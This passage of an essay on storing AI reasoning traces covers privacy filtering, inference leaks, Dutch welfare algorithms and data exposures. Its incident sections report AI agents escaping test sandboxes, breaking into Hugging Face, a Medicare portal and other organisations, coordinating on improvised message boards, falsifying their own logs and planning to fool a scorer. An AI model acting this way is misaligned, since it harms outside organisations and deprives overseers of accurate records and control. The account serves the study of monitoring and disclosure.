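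All these counts rely on exact text matches, ignoring only capitalization and spaces. If a model turned a date of birth into "in her early sixties", the test would record no leak. The data types also don't include health, which the van owner would most want to keep private.

A one-word reply can disclose private information without containing a name or number for a filter to remove. Otroshi Shahreza asked models yes-or-no questions about another person's diagnosis, and both sizes of Apertus, a Swiss open model, answered correctly 93% of the time.

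A model's refusal to answer can itself reveal private information. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, the larger Qwen3 model refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. If one person in ten has such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the chance that the person has one to one in four. A lender that hid every trace mentioning health would have the same problem, because staff could guess why a trace was missing.

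### Filtering 100,000 traces

Suppose the lender stores one trace for each of its 100,000 applications, 40% of the traces hold personal data, and a filter catches 95% of those. These rates are illustrative, and 40% is probably too low for lending, where almost any useful trace mentions income. The number of traces that still expose someone is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.40 \times (1 - 0.95) = 2{,}000$$

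The lender can't tell these 2,000 traces from the 60,000 that never held personal data. About one in 31 of the traces that pass the filter exposes someone's personal data. To reduce the 2,000 to 100, the filter would have to catch 99.75% of the traces that contain personal data.

The calculation also assumes that the filter either cleans a trace completely or misses it. A loan trace might contain an employer, an income, a clinic, a landlord and a date of birth. If the filter catches each item 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all five is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. About 9,000 of the 40,000 traces would still contain at least one of these items. A supplier that advertises "95% accuracy" should say whether the figure refers to items or whole traces.

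If the filter also wrongly flags 10% of the clean traces, the lender loses the use of another 6,000. Having staff check them would make them usable again, but more people would then be reading files.

### Conclusions that nobody supplied

Removing everything the applicant submitted still leaves the model's inferences. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer a person's location, income and sex from ordinary text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual test since then, in which a model guesses the attributes of people from text they wrote, and researchers who already know those attributes count the correct guesses.

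A model can score high on such a test without being good at guessing. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a model that saw a person's full background identified attributes such as occupation, religion or political leaning every time. But the researchers had taken the correct answers from that same background, so the model only had to find them. Realistic tests are hard to build because researchers lack real-world datasets for this purpose, according to *Beyond PII* (2025). *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of published privacy research addresses this kind of inference.

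In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test closer to the loan system, which combines documents from several sources. In each of their 1,000 invented cases, an agent could complete an ordinary task using two to five sources. Together, the sources revealed a sensitive conclusion that none of them revealed alone, and the task didn't require the agent to state it.

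One example involves an expense report. An employee's bank statement shows a restaurant bill, her calendar shows a lunch, her contact list identifies the other guest as a competitor's recruiter, and her search history includes a question about non-compete clauses. The agent infers that she may be looking for a new job and includes this in a report to her manager.

With reasoning turned off, six models stated the sensitive conclusion in 89% of their answers on average. The rate rose from 79% when the conclusion depended on two sources to 93% when it depended on five. Four of the models could also run with visible reasoning, and in that mode the conclusion appeared in 81% of answers and 82% of traces. In 11% of cases it appeared only in the trace, so an operator that checked only final answers would have missed it.

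Telling the reasoning models to include only what the task needed reduced the rate in answers to 70%. Qiao and colleagues wrote the cases so that a sensitive conclusion was available, so these rates don't measure how often it happens at a working company. They also don't measure accuracy, because the conclusion was always correct.

The lender's model has no such guarantee. Suppose 5% of applicants have a long-term illness, and the model labels 80% of them and 10% of everyone else "probably ill" (these rates are invented too). Among 100,000 applicants, it correctly labels 4,000 and wrongly labels 9,500. About seven in ten of the labels are false, even though the model classifies most applicants correctly.

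A false label can still hurt the person it describes. The van owner might lose her loan because she pays her mother's clinic bills, and she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. If the label leaked to her employer, it could harm her as much as a true one, and she might find it hard to prove she isn't ill.

Leakage tests can miss such labels. Green and colleagues compared the data in each trace with the facts in the invented profile, so their test would not have counted an illness that the model wrongly inferred. None of these experiments followed anyone whose data leaked, so they measure what traces and answers contain, not how much harm results.

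### What filtering takes from an auditor

The words that a privacy filter should remove may be the ones an auditor needs. In the earlier example, clinic payments decided 100 of 1,000 refusals. If the payments appeared as the deciding factor in a quarter of the affected traces and were only mentioned in nine others, an auditor who searched for "clinic" would find 34 traces. A filter that removed 95% of these mentions would leave one or two, which the auditor might dismiss as oddities.

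The lender could replace the words with labels instead of deleting them. If "payment to St Anne's Clinic" became "[health payment]", the auditor could still count how often health entered the reasoning, without learning where anyone was treated. But the label still marks the applicant as someone with health costs, so the lender would have to restrict access to the filtered traces as well. The label would also hide details that might matter, such as whether the model penalised payments to psychiatrists but not to dentists.

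The timing of the filter also matters. Green and colleagues replaced private data with placeholders after the model had reasoned but before it answered. On average, the models became about 8 percentage points worse at sharing the facts they should share and only 3 points better at withholding the others. A loan model could make a worse decision if the applicant's income were removed before it decided. The lender can avoid this by filtering only the stored copy, after the decision, but should leave the sealed original inputs unfiltered so that an auditor can rerun the case.

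## Cases in which records revealed a fault or lay unread

A city or company that runs an AI system may store the evidence of a fault for months or years before anyone looks at it. Three Dutch welfare systems and three incidents at AI companies show how such evidence came to light. These cases are public only because the evidence was found, so they can't show how often stored records contain a fault that nobody finds. Much of what is known about the company incidents comes from the companies themselves.

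### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to be committing fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an early investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which later examined the model in detail.

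That took nearly two years. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the city answered the reporters' public records requests with the source code, the list of 315 input variables and the results of its own performance tests. After about a year of further requests and negotiation, it also released the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing the privacy of the people in it, whom it had already investigated, and instead sent charts showing how common each value of each variable was. The charts came as a web page, and the reporters found real rows of the training data in the page's code.

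The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they were detailed enough that somebody who knew one of these people could probably have recognised them. The reporters' unusually deep outside audit relied partly on this leaked data. Rotterdam said that the disclosure should not have happened and reported it to its privacy officer. The reporters restricted access to the data and decided to delete it after publication.

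If the reporters had obtained the model but not the individual records, they could still have scored invented people. But they would have learned from the charts only how many recipients were young and how many were parents, not how many were both, so their invented people might have been unrealistic. They also ran every test on artificial records, which they had designed to look like the leaked ones.

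To test whether sex affected the score, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored each person twice. They ran similar tests for all the variables. The model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents, people with roommates, people short of money and people with addiction problems. Poor Dutch language skills also raised the score, and the Netherlands' human rights institute has found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination by origin. The inputs also included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

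The reporters couldn't tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men, because the city withheld information on who had turned out to have committed fraud, citing privacy. The training data also didn't represent all of Rotterdam's recipients. But the model performed poorly overall. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. If random checks found fraud in 10 of every 100 people, for example, checks on people the model chose would find it in 15, and the other 85 would be investigated for nothing.

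Rotterdam could have discovered much of this itself. Its code included a test of whether the model flagged too many people of one sex, age group, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it never used the test. The city also said it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it couldn't remove, so someone there had evidently checked for bias by 2021. By then, outside auditors had found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the article the Rainforest Journalism Fund carries.

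Someone who saw only outcomes would have had a list of people under investigation. If the list included sex and age, it might have shown that investigators were visiting a lot of young mothers, but it couldn't have shown whether the model, a neighbour's tip or a caseworker had prompted the visits.

Rotterdam may also be better than most cities. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over so much. Even so, according to The Markup (2023), the public did not have a full picture of how the model worked until six years after its introduction. A city with a worse model might have stayed out of the reporting by successfully resisting the requests.

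### Amsterdam's Smart Check

France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, according to the newsroom's article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam had repeatedly tested its own model, Smart Check, which it wanted to use to pick out welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The city left nationality, sex and age out of the inputs.

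Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published their examination of Smart Check in 2025. Amsterdam let them study the model and its bias test results. They worked from figures for groups of applicants and did not receive the applicants' files.

The city's tests showed that an early version of Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. Its developers narrowed the gap by giving some training examples more weight. When the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped it that November.

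If Amsterdam had seen only which applications the model flagged, it might have noticed the model's poor accuracy but not its bias. To detect the bias, the city needed the applicants' nationality and sex. It also had to compare the groups again on new applications, because the repair had looked successful on old ones. Giving reporters only totals protected applicants much better than Rotterdam's accidental leak did, but it meant the reporters had to trust the city to have counted correctly.

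### The childcare benefits affair

The Dutch Tax Administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large sums back. It used a machine-learning model, among other methods, to choose which parents to investigate, though Braun and colleagues note that how large a role the model played remains unclear.

In December 2021, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million for processing nationality data unlawfully in three ways. The benefits office should have deleted Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. Its system for automatically marking applications as risky used whether the applicant was Dutch as an indicator. The office also used nationality in its search for organised fraud.

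The parents received a demand for money but couldn't find out why the office had picked them. Some who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the system gave the officials who checked the risky applications by hand a high score but no reason for it.

This case suggests that an operator with full access won't necessarily catch its own faults. The Tax Administration had the nationality data, and its use of that data caused the harm. If it had deleted the second nationalities on time, nobody there could have misused them after 2014. But the data and the risk system's settings also allowed the regulator to prove the case. A lawyer who saw only the outcomes might have noticed that many of her clients had foreign backgrounds, but she couldn't have shown that nationality counted in the score. The records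 helped the parents only after a body outside the tax office, with the power to demand answers, read them.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, AI agents had to break into software inside an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

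OpenAI investigated and published a technical report. It also let three outside researchers investigate at its premises for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

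The researchers could establish the scale of the incident fairly well from these records. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Checking a log against a second record in this way is a good test for gaps in any log.

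The records also changed the account of the agents' motive. In July, before the outside report, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they had already worked out how to produce the code that counted as an answer. They didn't use it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and nobody could have learned about the agents' false belief from the attack alone.

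The two reports still don't quite agree. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, and that none of the attempts it observed to tamper with records of their actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found that in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7%, an agent had made its log show something other than what it did. The statements may refer to different logs. All the false entries they found were small, obvious trials, and they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A cryptographic commitment wouldn't have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when the system stored them.

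The transcripts were also hard to read because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, one person reading full-time would need about 78 years to finish them. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The researchers couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

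OpenAI chose the period the researchers could investigate, and could redact what they published. It assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the researchers got a broader set only after pointing out the limits of the first. Earlier misbehaviour in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems were outside their remit. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their editorial decisions. I'd trust their count of the agents more than their account of the agents' motives, which relies more heavily on passages an AI model chose from the transcripts.

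### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

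On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, staff found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders hadn't grasped the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

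Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI connected the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about odd activity on its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. The companies therefore identified the attacker through an ordinary security alert and a comparison of their records. In its account, OpenAI doesn't credit the agents' reasoning with helping in either step.

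The reasoning had been stored, though, and OpenAI later searched it, along with actions and outputs, across millions of runs. It found that cheating and serious cases of agents sharing information without permission had both increased during the training of the main model involved. OpenAI already had programs that monitored reasoning, but it had used them mainly to check employees' use of coding agents, not research tests. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he didn't know why the leading companies weren't doing it.

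OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Experiments with monitors make this plausible, but OpenAI built the expanded system knowing what it had missed. A lack of alerts was also only part of the problem. On 27 June, staff understood that the agents were communicating with one another and let the test continue. A new rule may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

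OpenAI would have learned almost nothing from the test results alone. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. In those results, an agent that spent days attacking another company and then failed its task would have looked much like any other agent that failed.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that outside researchers had found OpenAI agents using a German wiki as a message board, with account names like "OpenAIResearcher". The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers could read the public pages but had to guess what OpenAI knew. They inferred from the timing that the company's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

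### Anthropic's three-month delay

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to search its own records. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 stored test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had broken into the real systems of one of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so their records had been stored for 85 to 114 days before Anthropic found them.

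Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, left them able to reach real computers. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's working data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

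The stored records revealed these incidents. Anthropic doesn't name anyone who had been reading the records regularly, and it concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It adds that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner.

A spot check probably wouldn't have. If Anthropic's staff had opened 1% of the runs at random, about 1,400 transcripts, their chance of opening at least one of the six would have been

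$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 6\%$$

They would have needed to open about 15,400 transcripts to have an even chance. Staff could not have read all 141,006 in two days, so software must have done most of the searching. The search had a specific target, contact with the internet, which OpenAI's disclosure had suggested two days before.

For that search, a record of the models' actions could have been enough, because a connection to a real company's server appears in a network log. The models' reasoning was more useful for judging what they had done. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The score for each exercise would have shown only whether the model had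 found the hidden text it was looking for.

These were Anthropic's own tests, so the company could read the transcripts without opening customers' conversations, and the retention rules that AI providers adopted for customers in 2026 didn't prevent it. The transcripts became sensitive because the models had taken other organisations' credentials. Anthropic promised to publish one transcript with some details removed, but held back the rest to protect those organisations. It also said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all of them. No one outside the company has yet read the transcripts to check its count of three incidents.

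### The Medicare portal

While reviewing past runs, OpenAI found an older incident in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

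OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing what the company called billions of training and test runs. The company notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. For up to 54 days of the 83-day delay, OpenAI had the evidence but apparently didn't know what it showed. It then knew about the intrusion for at least another 29 days before telling the agency.

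Better monitoring could shorten only the first part. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says the second part arose because it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. The company accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia could have closed the hole in August if it had known.

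The notice also sat unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to an address for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff first looked at it in their daily check of the inbox.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told the organisations affected | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | A security alert, then matching credentials |
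| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | A search of stored test runs |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | A search of stored training and test runs |

Both searches of stored runs followed the Hugging Face break-in. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed its intruder, or OpenAI hadn't disclosed whose agents were responsible, the other two sets of records might still be unread. Other companies may hold similar records that they haven't searched, or have searched without saying so publicly.

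The Medicare task would presumably have produced an answer about medical spending. A person who read only that answer, even if every figure in it was correct, wouldn't have known that the agent had broken into a government server while looking for it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems also missed the intrusion, and that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. For now, that finding depends on OpenAI's reading of its own logs, which Australian investigators would need to compare with whatever the portal recorded that morning.

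## Cases in which stored records leaked or were put to other uses

A stored record is as informative to a thief as it is to an investigator. Personal data can leave a store of AI records by five routes, and the lender's files could take any of them:

- *Accidental exposure*: somebody sets up the storage wrongly, and strangers can open the files without breaking in.
- *Intrusion*: an attacker breaks in, perhaps with a loan officer's stolen password.
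- *Misuse by insiders*: an employee with permission to open files looks up a neighbour or sells a list of sick applicants.
- *Legal compulsion*: a court orders the lender to hand files to its opponents in a lawsuit.
- *Reuse for a new purpose*: the marketing department finds the label "probably a new child" and uses it to sell family loans.

### Storage that strangers could open

Three AI companies left conversations open to strangers in 2026. Outsiders found the fault each time.

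| | 302.ai | Chat & Ask AI | Bondu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What strangers could reach | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | About 300 million messages from over 25 million users, by the researcher's account | Over 50,000 transcripts of children's chats |
| Cause | A storage container open to the public | A database that let outsiders make themselves authorised users | A staff portal that accepted any Google account |
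| Who found it | Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site | An independent researcher who goes by Harry | Two security researchers |
| Evidence that anyone took data | None | Harry copied a sample | The researchers got in; the company reports no other misuse |

302.ai sells access to many companies' AI models through one account. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a leak of 22.72 terabytes of images, video, audio, documents and chats. Chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, but they contained users' prompts and the models' replies, and some included birth dates and home addresses. Among them were customer-support chats between a sex-doll manufacturer's chatbot and people who had probably never heard of 302.ai.

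Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The app stored the chats itself, as Fox News points out, so the model providers' storage rules did not cover that copy. Similarly, a lender could buy zero data retention from its model provider and still have every bank statement leaked by an intermediary that handled the data.

The app kept its data on Firebase, a Google service for running apps, which its developer, Codeway, had misconfigured. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, each user's file held a complete chat history, and some users had asked about suicide. Harry extracted about a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. The larger totals are his estimate of how much he could have accessed.

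Bondu makes a talking toy for children aged three to nine. Hassan (2026), a US senator, recounts in a letter to the company's chief executive that two researchers entered its portal with an ordinary Gmail account. They could read nearly every conversation children had had with the toy, as well as the children's names, birth dates and relatives' names. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that Bondu closed the portal quickly and found no evidence of misuse by anyone else.

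The data at 302.ai is known only to have been reachable. Outsiders did get into the other two companies' data, but they were researchers who reported the fault. Nobody has shown that a criminal copied any of these conversations. That is some reassurance, but how much depends on whether the company recorded who opened its files, since a company without such a record would also find no evidence of theft. Hassan rightly asked Bondu what its claim of no unauthorised access was based on.

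The length of an exposure also matters. Cybernews found the 302.ai files on 2 August, first notified the company on 11 August and saw on 8 September that the files had been closed, so strangers could have had up to 28 days after the warning to copy them. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* notes that nobody outside the company knows how long the files had been open before August. By contrast, Codeway reportedly fixed its apps within hours of Harry's warning.

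Records that people keep on their own machines can be exposed too. HotHardware also describes Moltbot, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Researchers found thousands of its control panels on the open internet with no password, exposing chat histories and the keys to users' other accounts.

### The reviewer's account and screen

Bondu's portal was a tool for staff, and any tool that lets staff read conversations is also a target for outsiders. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analyze this problem by treating human oversight as if it were software. They map the paths data takes through it and consider how someone could attack each one.

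The reviewer's login is an obvious target because it has more privileges than a customer's. An attacker could trick the reviewer into typing her password on a fake page, or intercept it if she works over a poorly secured connection. An AI agent with access to the wrong tools might also find her password and use it to approve its own work.

The loan officer's screen gathers an applicant's sensitive details in one place. She needs at least the applicant's finances to judge the AI system's output, just as a doctor needs the patient's information to judge an AI system's medical advice. An attacker who intercepts the data on its way to her screen gets all of it, including anything the lender added to help her find errors.

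An attacker with a stolen login can approve loans as well as read files, and the system will attribute those actions to the loan officer. The lender would then have a complete record with the wrong person's name on it. Ditz and colleagues also consider attackers who bribe or threaten the reviewer. If she can alter the logs, she can hide what she did for them, so the lender should keep the logs where reviewers can't change them.

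Ditz and colleagues analyze what could go wrong but don't estimate how often it does. None of the exposures above began with a stolen reviewer's password. Bondu comes closest, but its portal let in anyone with a Google account.

### Contractors who read Meta's chats

Four contract workers who reviewed chats with Meta's AI to help improve it told Business Insider that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Some users had talked to the chatbot as if it were a friend or partner, and had sent selfies and explicit photos. The contractors said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other technology companies.

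Meta sometimes supplied some of these details itself, including names, locations and hobbies, to help the AI give more personal replies, according to documents seen by Business Insider and described in The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*. A filter that cleaned only the users' messages would have left those details in.

Meta told Fortune that it has strict rules on access and deliberately limits what contractors see, and that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information. This largely agrees with what the workers said. Smith doesn't report that any of them misused the data, so this is a documented case of workers reading data they were allowed to see, and it can't show how often such access leads to abuse. Four workers' accounts also can't show how many of Meta's chats contain identifying details.

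The practice of having people review users' records is older than chatbots. Smith recalls reports from 2019 that Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, and similar reports about Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Xbox. The practice has continued even as models have improved, because companies still want people to judge the quality of the replies.

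Bondu also authorised many people to read children's conversations. Its website said that only core team members who needed personal data could see it, but one of the researchers said that everyone had access because the whole team shared customer support. Both statements could be true, since a small company can give every employee a job that requires reading those conversations.

Hassan asked Bondu how long it keeps transcripts and whether it would restrict employees' access. She also asked whether it monitors the chats for signs of child abuse, and whether it checks data for evidence of a crime before a parent deletes it. These questions show how hard it is to decide how much a company should read, because one that kept and read nothing would have good answers to the first two but could not look for abuse or evidence of a crime.

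### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

A lawsuit can expose stored records to people whom neither the operator nor its users chose. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles to build ChatGPT. The Times and other news publishers also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, and they wanted the chat logs as evidence.

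In May 2025 the court told OpenAI to stop deleting logs that might be relevant. Willison explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying business customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order harmed its users' privacy. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force, according to Law360, a legal news service.

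If the lender had sent applications to OpenAI on the default terms that summer, OpenAI could have kept the model's assessments of the applicants well past the usual 30 days because of a dispute about newspaper articles. A court can change a promised deletion date, but it is much harder for a court to reach data that the provider never stores.

The publishers and OpenAI next disputed how many conversations the publishers could see. OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed form and told the publishers it couldn't search the text without decompressing everything, so they agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* describes the sample as consumer chats from December 2022 to November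 2024.

OpenAI prepared the sample, then said it would use search terms to find the relevant conversations and hand over only those. The publishers said OpenAI was going back on an agreement to produce all 20 million conversations. In November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) relied on the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant. In a sample of 20 million, that is

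$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 200 \quad\text{to}\quad 20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00006 = 1{,}200$$

conversations. For each relevant one, the publishers would receive at least 16,000 others. OpenAI said that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. It also pointed out that the Times had claimed reporters' privilege over logs from its own use of an AI tool.

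Judge Wang thought that existing court orders and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" gave users enough protection. OpenAI answered that a whole conversation reveals far more than a fragment. It has a point, because a person who discusses her town, job and divorce over twenty messages may be recognisable without her name, and filters for personal data miss some of it. If one conversation in ten contained something identifying and the process cleaned 99% of those, 20,000 conversations would still identify someone. But they would go to the parties in a lawsuit, under court orders, which exposes them much less than an open storage container would.

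Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had given enough weight to privacy and noted that she had rejected OpenAI's proposal to run the search itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). The proposal would have let OpenAI, which was accused of copying, choose how to search for the copies, and a keyword search could miss an answer that closely paraphrased an article without naming its source.

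In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes them as recently discovered and anonymous, and reports that the parties had not yet discussed privacy safeguards for them. The conversations predate a filter OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may be better evidence than later chats.

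In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes a passage of the motion in which the publishers say the tools came to light when one of OpenAI's witnesses testified a second time. If the publishers' allegations are true, OpenAI could have searched for their articles from the start, and there might have been less reason to hand over millions of strangers' conversations.

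Rijo reported on 2 November 2026 that the judge had yet to decide the main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful (*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The van owner's lender could face a similar demand. If she sued for discrimination, her lawyers would want to compare her with thousands of other applicants, much as an auditor would. The lender could find it hard to refuse, and deleting files after she sued might count against it in court. It has to decide what to keep before anyone complains and follow that rule consistently.

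### Chats that Meta uses for advertising

An operator can also decide to use its records for a new purpose. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Meta would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements to show them. Users could opt out only by not using Meta AI.

Meta can use chatbot conversations to target advertisements without any outsider seeing them, because software can process them all. It can also announce the change in advance. But somebody who asked the chatbot about a rash might not have asked if she had known that her question could affect the advertisements she sees. EU privacy law limits such changes of purpose, and the lender would have trouble justifying advertisements based on clinic payments. Still, if the lender had already stored the label, using it for advertising would be technically easy.

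### Keeping less or letting fewer people read

An operator can reduce these risks by storing less or by letting fewer people open what it stores, though the two measures protect against different risks.

| Case | Would storing less have helped? | Would fewer authorised readers have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 302.ai | Yes | No, because strangers needed no permission |
| Chat & Ask AI | Yes | No, for the same reason |
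| Bondu | Yes | Only if the company had then closed or secured the portal |
| Rotterdam's training data, left in a web page's code | Yes, if the city had removed the rows | No |
| Meta's contractors | Yes, if Meta had removed personal details before review | Yes |
| ChatGPT's logs | Yes, if OpenAI had deleted them before the dispute | No, because the judge decides who reads them |
| Meta's advertising | Yes | No, because software can do the reading |

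Four of the seven cases resulted from faulty storage or configuration, one from people with permission to read the records, one from a court, and one from a company's decision about its own data. These cases suggest that a lender that cut its list of authorised readers from 200 to ten, but kept every bank statement in one badly configured database, would still face the larger risk.

A rough calculation shows when that conclusion holds. Let $N$ be the number of stored files, $p$ the yearly chance that the lender leaves the store open, $r$ the number of authorised readers, $q$ the yearly chance that any one of them misuses the access, and $m$ the number of files involved in each misuse. The average number of files exposed in a year is about

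$$pN + rqm$$

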